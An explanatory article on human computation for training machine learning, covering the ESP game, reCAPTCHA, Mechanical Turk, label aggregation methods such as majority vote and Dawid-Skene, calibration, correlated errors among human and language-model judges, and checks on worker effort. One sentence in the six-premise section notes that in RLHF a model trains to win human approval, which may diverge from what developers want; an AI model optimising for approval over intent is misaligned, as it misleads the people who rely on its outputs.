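# Human computation for training and supervising machine learning: when crowds help and when they do not

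## What human computation is, and the case for using it to train machines

Human computation is computation in which people carry out the steps that machines do badly. A program splits a problem into small pieces, sends people the pieces it cannot handle, and uses their answers much as it would use the output of other software. Machine learning developers have used people in this way for two decades, mostly to produce data for training and testing models.

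The modern sense of "human computation" comes from the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, whose 2005 doctoral thesis described "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". Quinn and Bederson (2011) drew two tests from existing definitions in their survey of the field, *Human Computation*. The problem has to be one that a computer might one day solve, which is why von Ahn's "yet" matters, and the system, rather than the person, has to direct the work.

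That second test excludes Wikipedia editors, who choose which articles to write, from Quinn and Bederson's definition. They also exclude Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, because people made those links for their own reasons, often before the algorithm existed. Ordinary computer use fails the test too, since someone writing a letter in a word processor decides what happens next.

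Crowdsourcing and human computation overlap but are different. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word "crowdsourcing" for taking a job from an employee and offering it to a large, undefined group through an open call. Human computation uses people in place of computers. A translation project can be both, but a public contest to design a logo is only crowdsourcing, and a single translator working behind an automated translation service would be only human computation.

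An expert annotator is someone a developer has chosen and trained for knowledge of the subject, such as a radiologist who outlines tumours in scans. A crowd worker is usually not an expert, and does small tasks through an online platform for pay, for fun or as a volunteer. Both can take part in human computation, but they differ greatly in price and in what a developer can sensibly ask them to do.

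### Labels, gold answers and agreement

Most of this work serves supervised learning. A developer gathers examples, such as photographs, and labels each one with the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on labelled examples not used in training. A wrong label can therefore teach the model something false during training, or make a correct answer count as an error during testing.

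People supply more than labels, though:

- labels proper, such as a category for an image or a transcription of a word;
- written examples, such as a translated sentence or a question with its answer;
- corrections to something a machine has produced;
- comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is better (the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF);
- scoring rules, which set out in words what a good output must contain, so that another person or a model can do the marking.

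A gold answer is one that the developer treats as correct and uses to check workers or models, though it may be wrong. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, has been the standard test of image recognition for over a decade. After annotators rechecked 625 of its classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that much of the newer models' apparent weakness came from faulty gold labels.

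For fresh data there is usually no gold answer, which is why someone is paying for labels in the first place. What a developer can do is give the same items to two or more people and see how often they agree. The raw percentage misleads, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

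Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and each marks 5 as abusive, but only 2 of the comments they mark are the same. Each marks 3 that the other lets pass, and both let 92 pass, so they agree on 94 of the 100. Even two people marking 5 comments each at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, of the comments. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

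Compare a real case. For *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a test of models that read images, pairs of annotators labelled 120 examples and agreed 86% of the time. Each image called for a choice between two stages of a process, so the researchers put chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.36 / 0.50, a kappa of 0.72. The raw agreement is lower than in the example of the comments and the kappa is nearly twice as high. (The 50% is probably a little generous. The 86% averages in some other questions with lopsided answers, where chance agreement runs higher.)

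Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, so it suits crowds, where different people label different items. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), two or three people judged whether each answer to a question about an image was correct. They agreed 98.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.86. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 88%, presumably because nearly all the answers were correct.

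None of these measures says whether the annotators are right. Two people who misread the instructions in the same way will agree perfectly.

### The ESP game

In 2003, search engines found pictures by the text around them. A Google search for "car" returned a map of Chicago named car.gif as its first result. Programs that labeled pictures from their contents did badly, and one of the better ones gave reasonable results for only 80 of the 371 words it covered. Paying people to label the whole web was not feasible. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) described a way to get the labels without paying for them.

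The ESP game paired strangers at random over the internet. Both players saw the same picture and typed guesses, without seeing each other's, until they had both typed the same word. That word became a label for the picture, and both players scored points. Each pair had two and a half minutes to get through fifteen pictures.

The players were told to "think like each other", and nobody asked them to describe anything. But the picture was the only thing the two strangers had in common, so typing what was in it was the easiest way to score.

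Without restrictions, players would have kept agreeing on general words such as "man" or "picture". So once a pair had agreed on a word, it became a taboo word for that picture, and later pairs could not use it, its plural, or a phrase containing it. Up to six taboo words could appear beside a picture, and each one pushed players towards more specific words. The game retired a picture when pairs kept passing on it because they had run out of words. Von Ahn and Dabbish counted a word after one pair had agreed on it, though a stricter version could have required several pairs.

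The game's designers worried about cheating. If enough players agreed in advance to type "a" for every picture, they would get high scores while producing useless labels. Random pairing made this hard to arrange. New games started only at 30-second intervals, so that friends could not get paired by logging in at the same moment, and partners had to have different internet addresses. A sudden drop in the time that pairs took to agree would reveal large-scale cheating, and the server could then match people with recordings of earlier players, against whom the strategy would not work.

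In four months, 13,630 people played, producing 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80% came back on another day, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each, which is more than 50 hours. Each pair produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people (2,500 pairs) playing around the clock would produce about 14 million labels a day and could give each of the 425 million images in Google's index one label within 31 days.

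The labels did well in two tests. In the first, fifteen people who had never played the game looked at 20 images with six labels each. They said that, on average, 5.1 of the six labels would help describe the image to someone who could not see it, and only 0.1 had nothing to do with the image. In the second, another fifteen people wrote their own descriptions of 20 images, and for every image their three most common words were already among the game's labels. However, 20 images is a small sample, and it came from the 1,023 images that had already collected more than five labels, which may well have been easier to label than the rest.

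Von Ahn and Dabbish had machine learning in mind from the start. They wrote that a program that could label images by itself remained the more important goal. Part of the reason such programs had made limited progress was the lack of large databases of labelled images, which the game could build.

### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep automated programs out, typically by asking visitors to type a string of distorted characters. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, estimated that people solved more than 100 million of these a day, and the effort was wasted. At the time, libraries and companies were scanning old books, but optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, failed on about 20% of the words in older, faded prints. reCAPTCHA gave those words to website visitors to read.

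Two OCR programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. People saw only the marked words. The sorting worked well. Both programs had correctly read 99.74% of the unmarked words, and at least one had misread about 96% of the marked ones.

A website visitor then saw two distorted words in random order, the suspicious word and a control word for which the system already had the answer. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system accepted them as human and recorded their reading of the suspicious word as a plausible guess.

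Aggregation combines several people's answers into one, and reCAPTCHA did this by weighted vote. Each human answer counted as one vote, each OCR program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two people and one program were therefore enough to settle a word if they agreed, while a reading that neither program had produced needed three people. When the first three people agreed with each other and differed from both programs, the word also became a control word for later visitors, which added to the system's stock of gold answers without an expert. If six visitors asked for a different word, reCAPTCHA discarded the original as unreadable.

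Two answers were enough to settle 67.87% of the words. Redundancy, the number of answers collected for each item, works out at roughly 2.6 on average. It could stay that low because worker accuracy (the probability that a worker gives the correct label, usually written *p*) was high. Visitors passed the test 96.1% of the time.

To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles printed between 1860 and 1970, a total of 24,080 words. reCAPTCHA got 216 words wrong (99.1% accuracy), while standard OCR software got 3,976 wrong (83.5%). The professional transcription, meant to be the answer key, contained 189 errors. The researchers found these by checking each mismatch by hand, a method that would miss any error the professionals and reCAPTCHA shared.

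In its first year, the system deciphered over 440 million words. Visitors took no longer to solve its challenges than a conventional CAPTCHA, averaging 13.06 seconds compared with 13.51.

The two systems worked for much the same reasons. Almost anyone can recognize a dog in a picture or read a smudged word in a few seconds, and the software of the time could not. A program could also easily check answers it didn't have beforehand, either by comparing the answers of two strangers or by including a word whose reading was already known. Neither design helps much with the many tasks that are easy for some people and hard for machines but offer no such check.

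Machines now do much of this work. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) combined OCR, a language model and a script written by coding agents to extract records from directories printed in 1912 and 1921. They recovered about 98% of the records in a manual transcription, and processing charges were about €0.03 a page, compared with €14.70 by hand. For image tagging, the ESP game's task, *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) reports that machine labels reach 50% to 80% of human quality for as little as a thousandth of the cost.

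### Paying for answers

Few labelling jobs can be made into a good game, and even fewer can be built into a login page, so developers pay people to do the rest. From 2005 they usually did this through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside.

*Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018), a survey for machine-learning researchers, described how a crowdsourcing platform worked. Requesters posted small jobs, known as human intelligence tasks or HITs, at a stated price. They could restrict a job to workers in a certain country, or to those whose past requesters had approved, say, 97% of their work. Workers chose jobs from a list and were paid once the requester approved their work. Many requesters also mixed in tasks with known, or "gold", answers, which serve the same purpose as reCAPTCHA's control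 word.

The pay was low. Around 2010, about 90% of tasks paid ten cents or less, according to Quinn and Bederson. Some people still lived on it. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalled turning to the platform in 2015, when illness made it necessary to work from home, and working on it full time.

Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 190 countries, though that count was not recent. In August 2026 the company announced that it would close the marketplace permanently on 30 September. The Next Web reported in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) that demand for human answers had moved to newer firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which sell selected workforces and expert annotation rather than the work of anyone with a few minutes to spare, as Mechanical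 Turk did.

### The case in six premises

The argument for training machines on such answers is that supervised learning needs more labels than a developer's own staff can write, and large numbers of people online will supply them quickly and cheaply. Each person makes mistakes, but a program can collect several answers to each item and combine them, for instance by majority vote. The model then gets a large supply of mostly correct answers and learns to produce more like them.

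The case for using human computation to train machines rests on six premises, whose importance varies by project. Someone digitising a newspaper, for example, can mostly ignore the last two, because a printed word has one right reading.

1. People do the task better than the available machine. In 2003 nobody needed to argue for this. It is a claim about a particular task at a particular date, however, and the price of the machine belongs in the comparison along with its accuracy.

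2. Workers try, and the work is their own. Players of the ESP game wanted points and visitors to a website wanted to get in, and careless typing got them neither. A paid worker may earn the same few cents for a careless answer as for a careful one, unless somebody checks. Quinn and Bederson warned that payment gives people a reason to cheat and that anonymity makes it easier.

3. Their errors are independent enough to cancel. If one person in ten misreads a word, and each misreads it differently, a vote will sort it out. If all of them misread it in the same way, the vote confirms the mistake. Most of reCAPTCHA's remaining errors came from the OCR software, which had cut the page into words in the wrong places or missed a word entirely. More votes could not have repaired those, because every visitor saw the same badly cut image.

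4. The remaining errors do little harm, or someone can correct them. Von Ahn and Dabbish accepted that some of their labels would be meaningless, since image search was so poor that it would improve anyway. Training a model is a different use. Much depends on whether the errors are random label noise, which has nothing to do with the content of the example, or systematic label error, which follows a pattern that a model can learn.

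5. Disagreement is error. Two transcribers who read the same word differently cannot both be right, so it makes sense to pick a winner and drop the other answer. But two ESP players who typed "dog" and "leash" for the same picture were both right. And when two people differ over whether a joke is offensive, it is not obvious that either has made a mistake.

6. What people approve is what the developer wants. The ESP game already shows a small gap here. Its designers wanted descriptions, its players earned points for matching a stranger, and it took taboo words to stop "man" from winning every time. The gap can grow much wider in RLHF, where people say which output they prefer and a model then trains to win their approval.

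## Combining the answers of several workers

A developer who asks several people the same question relies on the third premise, that their mistakes are independent enough to cancel out. If so, a few mediocre workers can together match a good one. But when workers tend to make the same mistakes, the developer may pay for ten answers that are only as useful as three independent ones.

### Majority vote

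Suppose that an item has two possible labels, that every worker has the same accuracy *p*, and that one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. For an odd number of workers, 2*N* + 1, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, gave the probability *q* that the majority picks the correct label:

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^{i}$$

Here *i* is the number of wrong answers, and the sum runs over every case in which they are the minority. Take three workers at *p* = 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. The same sum gives these values for other crowds:

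| Worker accuracy | 1 worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 11 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |

Each extra pair of workers improves accuracy less than the pair before, and when the workers are good, there is soon little left to gain. Whether the extra labels are worth their price depends on what else the money could buy. In the bottom row, where workers are wrong more often than right, adding workers makes the combined answer more likely to be wrong.

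The threshold of one half applies only when there are two labels. If people read a smudged word correctly 40% of the time and their mistakes are spread over dozens of different misreadings, the correct reading will still get the most votes if the crowd is large enough. Voting fails when more people choose one particular wrong answer than the right one.

Real workers also differ in accuracy, and then the best of them may do better alone. Sheng and colleagues worked out the case of three workers with accuracies *p* − *d*, *p* and *p* + *d*, whose majority is right with probability

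$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3 + (2p-1)\,d^2$$

When three workers have accuracies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, a majority vote reaches 0.785 and beats all three. With accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, it reaches 0.788, so the developer would do better to use only the best worker, provided the developer knows which one that is. For accuracies of *p* − *d*, *p* and *p* + *d* with *p* = 0.7, the vote and the best worker are equally accurate when *d* is about 0.087.

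### Weighting the workers

A developer who knows each worker's accuracy can use it to calculate the probability of each label, which is better than taking a plain vote or relying on a single worker. Suppose one worker with accuracy 0.9 labels a comment abusive, two workers with accuracy 0.6 label it harmless, and abusive and harmless comments are equally common. If the comment is abusive, the first worker is right and the other two are wrong, and the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the comment is harmless, the chance of these labels is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore four to one that the comment is abusive, a probability of 0.8, even though the majority voted harmless.

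Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote, in which each worker's vote counts for

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The worker with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and the two with accuracy 0.6 have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. It would take six workers with accuracy 0.6 to outvote the first. With these three workers, a plain majority vote is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and a worker with accuracy 0.4 has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

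It is difficult to find out how accurate each worker is. A developer can test workers on gold answers, but there may be few of those or none. The same problem arose in medicine before it did in machine learning. When several doctors take the same patient's history and record different things, nobody has the true history to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

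Their method describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for every true label and a column for every answer. Each cell holds the probability that the worker gives that answer when that label is true. A matrix holds more than a single accuracy figure, because a worker may catch nearly all abusive comments and still wrongly flag many harmless ones. Vaughan sets out the procedure as a loop:

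1. Give each item a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional labels as true. For each worker, count how often each answer went with each label, and turn the counts into a confusion matrix. Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Treat the matrices as correct, and use them to work out the most likely label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

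In the full version, step 3 gives every label a probability, and step 2 then counts an item that is 80% likely to be abusive as 0.8 of an abusive item and 0.2 of a harmless one. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". EM is a general technique for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a label is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the probability that each worker would give the answer they gave if that label were true. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, worked through an example with two categories, of which category 1 covers 20% of the items and category 2 the other 80%:

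| Worker | Answers 1 when the truth is 1 | Answers 1 when the truth is 2 | Answer to this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three workers chose category 1. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but its probability would still be 66% if the two categories were equally common.

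The method also copes with some bad workers. If a worker gives the same mix of answers whatever the item shows, the rows of their matrix are identical and their answers cancel out of the calculation. When there are only two labels, a worker who always gives the wrong one is as informative as a worker who is always right, once the method has estimated their matrix correctly. But the loop starts from the majority vote, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many such workers it cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones.

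Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Many later models give each item its own difficulty, so that a mistake on a blurry photograph counts less against a worker than a mistake on a clear one. Others give workers separate skills for different kinds of item. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) lists further variants, including models that group workers into communities with similar confusion matrices and one that lets a worker's attention vary over time. The newer models do not always do better. Vaughan reports a comparison of seventeen algorithms in which different ones performed best on different datasets and Dawid and Skene's 1979 model still performed fairly well.

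### Can one trust the probabilities?

Most of these methods produce a probability along with each label, which a developer might use to decide which items to send to an expert. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked this on 39 datasets labelled by people and found that some common methods give probabilities that are too high, while others give probabilities that are too low.

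Majority vote is underconfident if one reads the share of votes as a probability. For example, when five independent workers at *p* = 0.7 split four to one, the vote share is 80%, but the winning label is 93% likely by Bayes' rule. Dawid and Skene's method, GLAD (a well-known model that includes item difficulty) and CrowdFM (a recent neural network trained on synthetic crowds) are all overconfident.

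Singer and colleagues grouped labels with similar stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, 13.6 for Dawid-Skene, 13.7 for GLAD and 12.5 for CrowdFM. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. This softens or sharpens the probabilities without changing which label wins. It cut the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene and 4.3 for CrowdFM, but only to 10.6 for majority vote. Averaging majority vote with Dawid-Skene before scaling reduced the gap from 10.6 to 8.5 points. Both corrections need some items with gold answers to find the right power.

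Singer and colleagues also proved that an aggregator using Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated if its assumptions are true. So the overconfidence must come from false assumptions or from poor estimates of the workers' reliability. One likely cause is the assumption that workers err independently once the true label is fixed. A method that makes this assumption counts the same mistake by ten people as ten separate pieces of evidence.

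### When workers make the same mistakes

Workers can make the same mistake because an image is badly cut, as in reCAPTCHA, or because the right answer is hard to spot. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators tended to miss the same names. Workers also talk to each other, and Vaughan's survey describes them as members of a busy communication network rather than isolated individuals. One person may also answer from several accounts.

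Let *r* be the average correlation between two workers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the workers always fail on the same items. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *n* voters:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent voters the last factor is 1. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary just as much:

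$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten workers at *r* = 0.3 count as 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent workers. Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 3.3. Even at *r* = 0.1, a thousand workers count as about ten.

This formula measures how steady the vote is, which is not quite the same as its accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) separates two cases. If shared influences make some items harder but the typical voter is still right more than half the time on each, a big enough crowd will get them all right, though its accuracy will rise more slowly as it grows. If those influences make the typical voter right less than half the time on some items, the crowd will get those items wrong however large it grows.

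A made-up example shows how much correlated errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose that workers are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Their overall accuracy is 75%, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.12. The majority-vote formula for *p* = 0.75 gives 90% accuracy for five workers and 100% for an unlimited number. The actual figures are 86% and 90%, because most workers get the trick questions wrong.

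Some questions can mislead most people even when they answer independently. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, as Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reported; the capital is Harrisburg. Philadelphia's size and fame are enough to mislead many people. Giving extra weight to those who feel sure doesn't reliably help, because a misconception can feel just like knowledge.

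Prelec and colleagues partly solved this problem by also asking each person how other people will answer. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know that it is Harrisburg often also know that most others don't, so they predict a majority for "yes". People who think it is Philadelphia predict the same. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no". PsyPost reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnoses and art prices, and 48% fewer on the capitals alone. The method needs some people who know both the answer and the common mistake, and it adds a question to every item.

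Much of the recent evidence on how voters' errors correlate concerns language models, which have taken over some of this judging work and will all answer every item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent voters.

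Larger panels in other studies fared little better. Ten models counted as 3.5 independent judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 32 models gave between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes by the same formula in the work of Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. People do much better than the models, but the comparison favours people because the majority of the human annotators defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most of them shared would not count as an error.

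Weighting workers by their estimated reliability does not correct correlated errors either. On the same 1,000 sentence pairs, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain vote. The method repeatedly weights workers by how well their answers match the current labels. If most workers make the same mistake, it becomes the label, so they are rated as reliable and the worker who answered correctly loses weight.

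Some models are designed to account for this. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) splits each true label into hidden subtypes, so that the items many workers get wrong together can form their own group. Its method had the highest average accuracy of ten methods tested on 17 real datasets. This approach helps when the votes across many items reveal a pattern, but no method could tell from the votes on Philadelphia alone whether the popular answer was correct.

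### Crowds against experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) did the most to suggest that combining workers' answers works in practice. Snow and colleagues took five language tasks that already had expert labels, put them on Mechanical Turk, and collected ten answers to every item. The experiment produced 21,690 labels for $25.82.

| Task | Items | Ten workers combined, against the expert labels | Cost |
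|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 headlines, 7 scales each | correlation of 0.69 (a single expert: 0.60) | $2.00 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 pairs | correlation of 0.952 (an earlier study: 0.958) | $0.20 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 89.7% correct (experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96%) | $8.00 |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% correct | $13.86 |
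| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 sentences | 99.4% correct | $1.76 |

The emotion ratings allowed the closest comparison, because six experts had rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how well each expert's ratings correlated with those of the other five, then tested how many workers' ratings they had to average to do as well. They needed four workers when they pooled all seven scales, but the number varied widely between emotions. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. Even ten workers were not enough for fear, with a correlation of 0.689 against the expert's 0.711. Matching an expert was also a low standard on some scales. For anger, a single expert's ratings had a correlation of only 0.459 with those of the other experts.

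The crowd disagreed with the gold answers on the meaning of "president" only once, by nine votes to one, and the crowd was right. The sentence began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", but the gold answer gave the meaning as the head of a company. Correcting that error raised the crowd's accuracy to 100%.

Weighting helped on two of the harder tasks. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's confusion matrix from items with expert labels, instead of using Dawid and Skene's loop. Averaged over crowds of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by 4.0% on the sentence pairs and 3.4% on the order of events. Singer and colleagues also included the sentence pairs among their datasets. On those pairs, majority vote's stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by 16.9 points and Dawid-Skene's by 6.8, so Dawid-Skene's overconfidence was the smaller error in this case.

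Snow and colleagues then trained a simple program on the emotion ratings of the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. The program gave each word the average score of the training headlines that contained it, and scored a new headline by averaging its words' scores. When it was trained on one expert's ratings, its scores had an average correlation of 0.122 with the other experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.137 when it was trained on a single crowd rating per headline, and 0.191 with ten. Training on one crowd rating per headline gave better results than training on one expert's ratings on five of the seven scales, which is surprising because individual workers were clearly worse than experts at the rating itself. The researchers suggest that an expert's bias affects the ratings of all 100 headlines, whereas a set of crowd ratings comes from several people whose biases partly cancel.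 Premise 3 would then apply across items instead of within one. But a correlation of 0.19 is poor, and a better program might have learned more from the experts' ratings.

All five tasks offered a short list of answers or a number on a scale, and needed no training. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, cited a study that found the opposite for word meanings. They noted that the words in that study had an average of 9.5 meanings to choose from, while "president" had three.

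In *Anveshan*, Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) had five or six trained annotators label 100 uses of each of ten common words, and about fourteen Mechanical Turk workers do the same for three of the words. The trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on "long", 0.54 on "fair" and 0.49 on "quiet". The crowd reached 0.15, 0.25 and 0.08, the last of which is little better than chance. The researchers then searched the crowd for subgroups that agreed as well as the same number of trained annotators. They found none for "long" or "quiet", and one group of five for "fair". Since there were about 2,000 possible groups of five, that one group is weak evidence that the crowd contained a reliable subgroup.

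They found that trained annotators agreed with each other more than a larger number of untrained ones did, and concluded that the trained annotators were superior. But they had no gold answers and did not check whether the crowd's combined answers were accurate. A group whose members agree only slightly can still produce accurate labels if it is large and its errors are scattered.

Fort and colleagues listed other failures. In one, untrained workers scored automatic summaries and could not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems that had written them. In another, an ordinary machine-learning program sorted businesses into categories better than the workers did, so premise 1 failed there as well.

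Passonneau returned to word meanings with Carpenter and got a better result from the crowd. They took about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words, collected 20 to 25 answers per sentence, and combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method. To qualify, workers needed a 98% approval rate and 20,000 completed tasks. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for one from a trained student. Passonneau and Carpenter judged the crowd's labels to be at least as good as the students', partly because the model gave most of them a probability above 99%. Those probabilities may be too high, since Singer and colleagues later found the method overconfident, and there was again no independent answer key to check the labels against.

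Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from the dictionary more than from the workers. For the verb "meet", the students often chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", where most of the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's next edition dropped the crowd's sense of "meet" and the students' preferred sense of the noun "date".

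## Whether workers try, and whether the work is their own

Weighting workers by their accuracy reduces the influence of inaccurate workers but does not explain their errors. Some may not be trying, or may be submitting work that is not their own, contrary to Premise 2. But conscientious workers can also give wrong answers if the task is too hard for them or they understand the instructions differently from whoever wrote them. A developer needs to know the cause, because dismissing careless workers does not fix a badly worded question.

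| Cause | What the answers tend to look like | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Errors cluster on hard items, and the easy ones are right | Training, or a different worker |
| Lack of effort | One label throughout, or a mix that has little to do with the items | Checks and better incentives |
| Unclear instructions | Many workers make the same mistake, or they split into groups that each answer consistently | Rewriting the instructions |
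| A machine wrote the answer | Fluent answers that resemble each other, with pasted text in the keystroke logs | Requests, logging, a better platform |

These patterns overlap. Someone who takes "abusive" to exclude jokes will look unskilled until you find that a dozen others read the word the same way. One easy test is to show people the same item twice, some time apart. People who guess often contradict themselves, while people who misread the instructions usually repeat the same wrong answer.

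### Errors that come with the job

Employers cause some of the errors. For the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, union members and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers at contractors of large technology companies and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics.

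A union has an interest in such findings, and the survey figures are workers' opinions rather than measured error rates. But if the workers are right, their labels will contain errors that look like carelessness, mostly on the items that take longest. Workers with the same time limit would tend to get the same items wrong, so a majority vote would not remove the errors.

The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. People in that position have a reason to take any task that comes up, including ones they don't know how to do.

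According to Kauffman, Amazon and its supporters argued over the years that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job. Kauffman replies from experience that there was no meaningful choice, and that the work was marketed to carers, single parents and people with disabilities, who had few other options.

### Gold questions, tests and approval rates

The standard check on effort is the gold question, an item with a known answer hidden among the others. Suppose a worker must get at least 8 out of 10 gold questions right, each with two possible answers. Someone guessing at random will pass only 5.5% of the time, but an honest worker with an accuracy of 0.8 will fail 32% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 will fail 7% of the time. More gold questions would better separate honest workers from guessers, but the developer pays for each one without getting a new label.

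If 95% of comments are harmless and the gold questions follow the same proportion, a worker who always answers "harmless" will score about 95%. The developer therefore has to include more abusive comments among the gold questions than occur naturally. Workers also talk to each other, so a gold question that many people see may not stay secret. Where a question has no settled answer, a gold question mainly tests whether the worker agrees with the developer.

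A qualification test before the work begins can show whether people have the skill and understand the instructions, but someone who concentrates during the test may not concentrate during the work.

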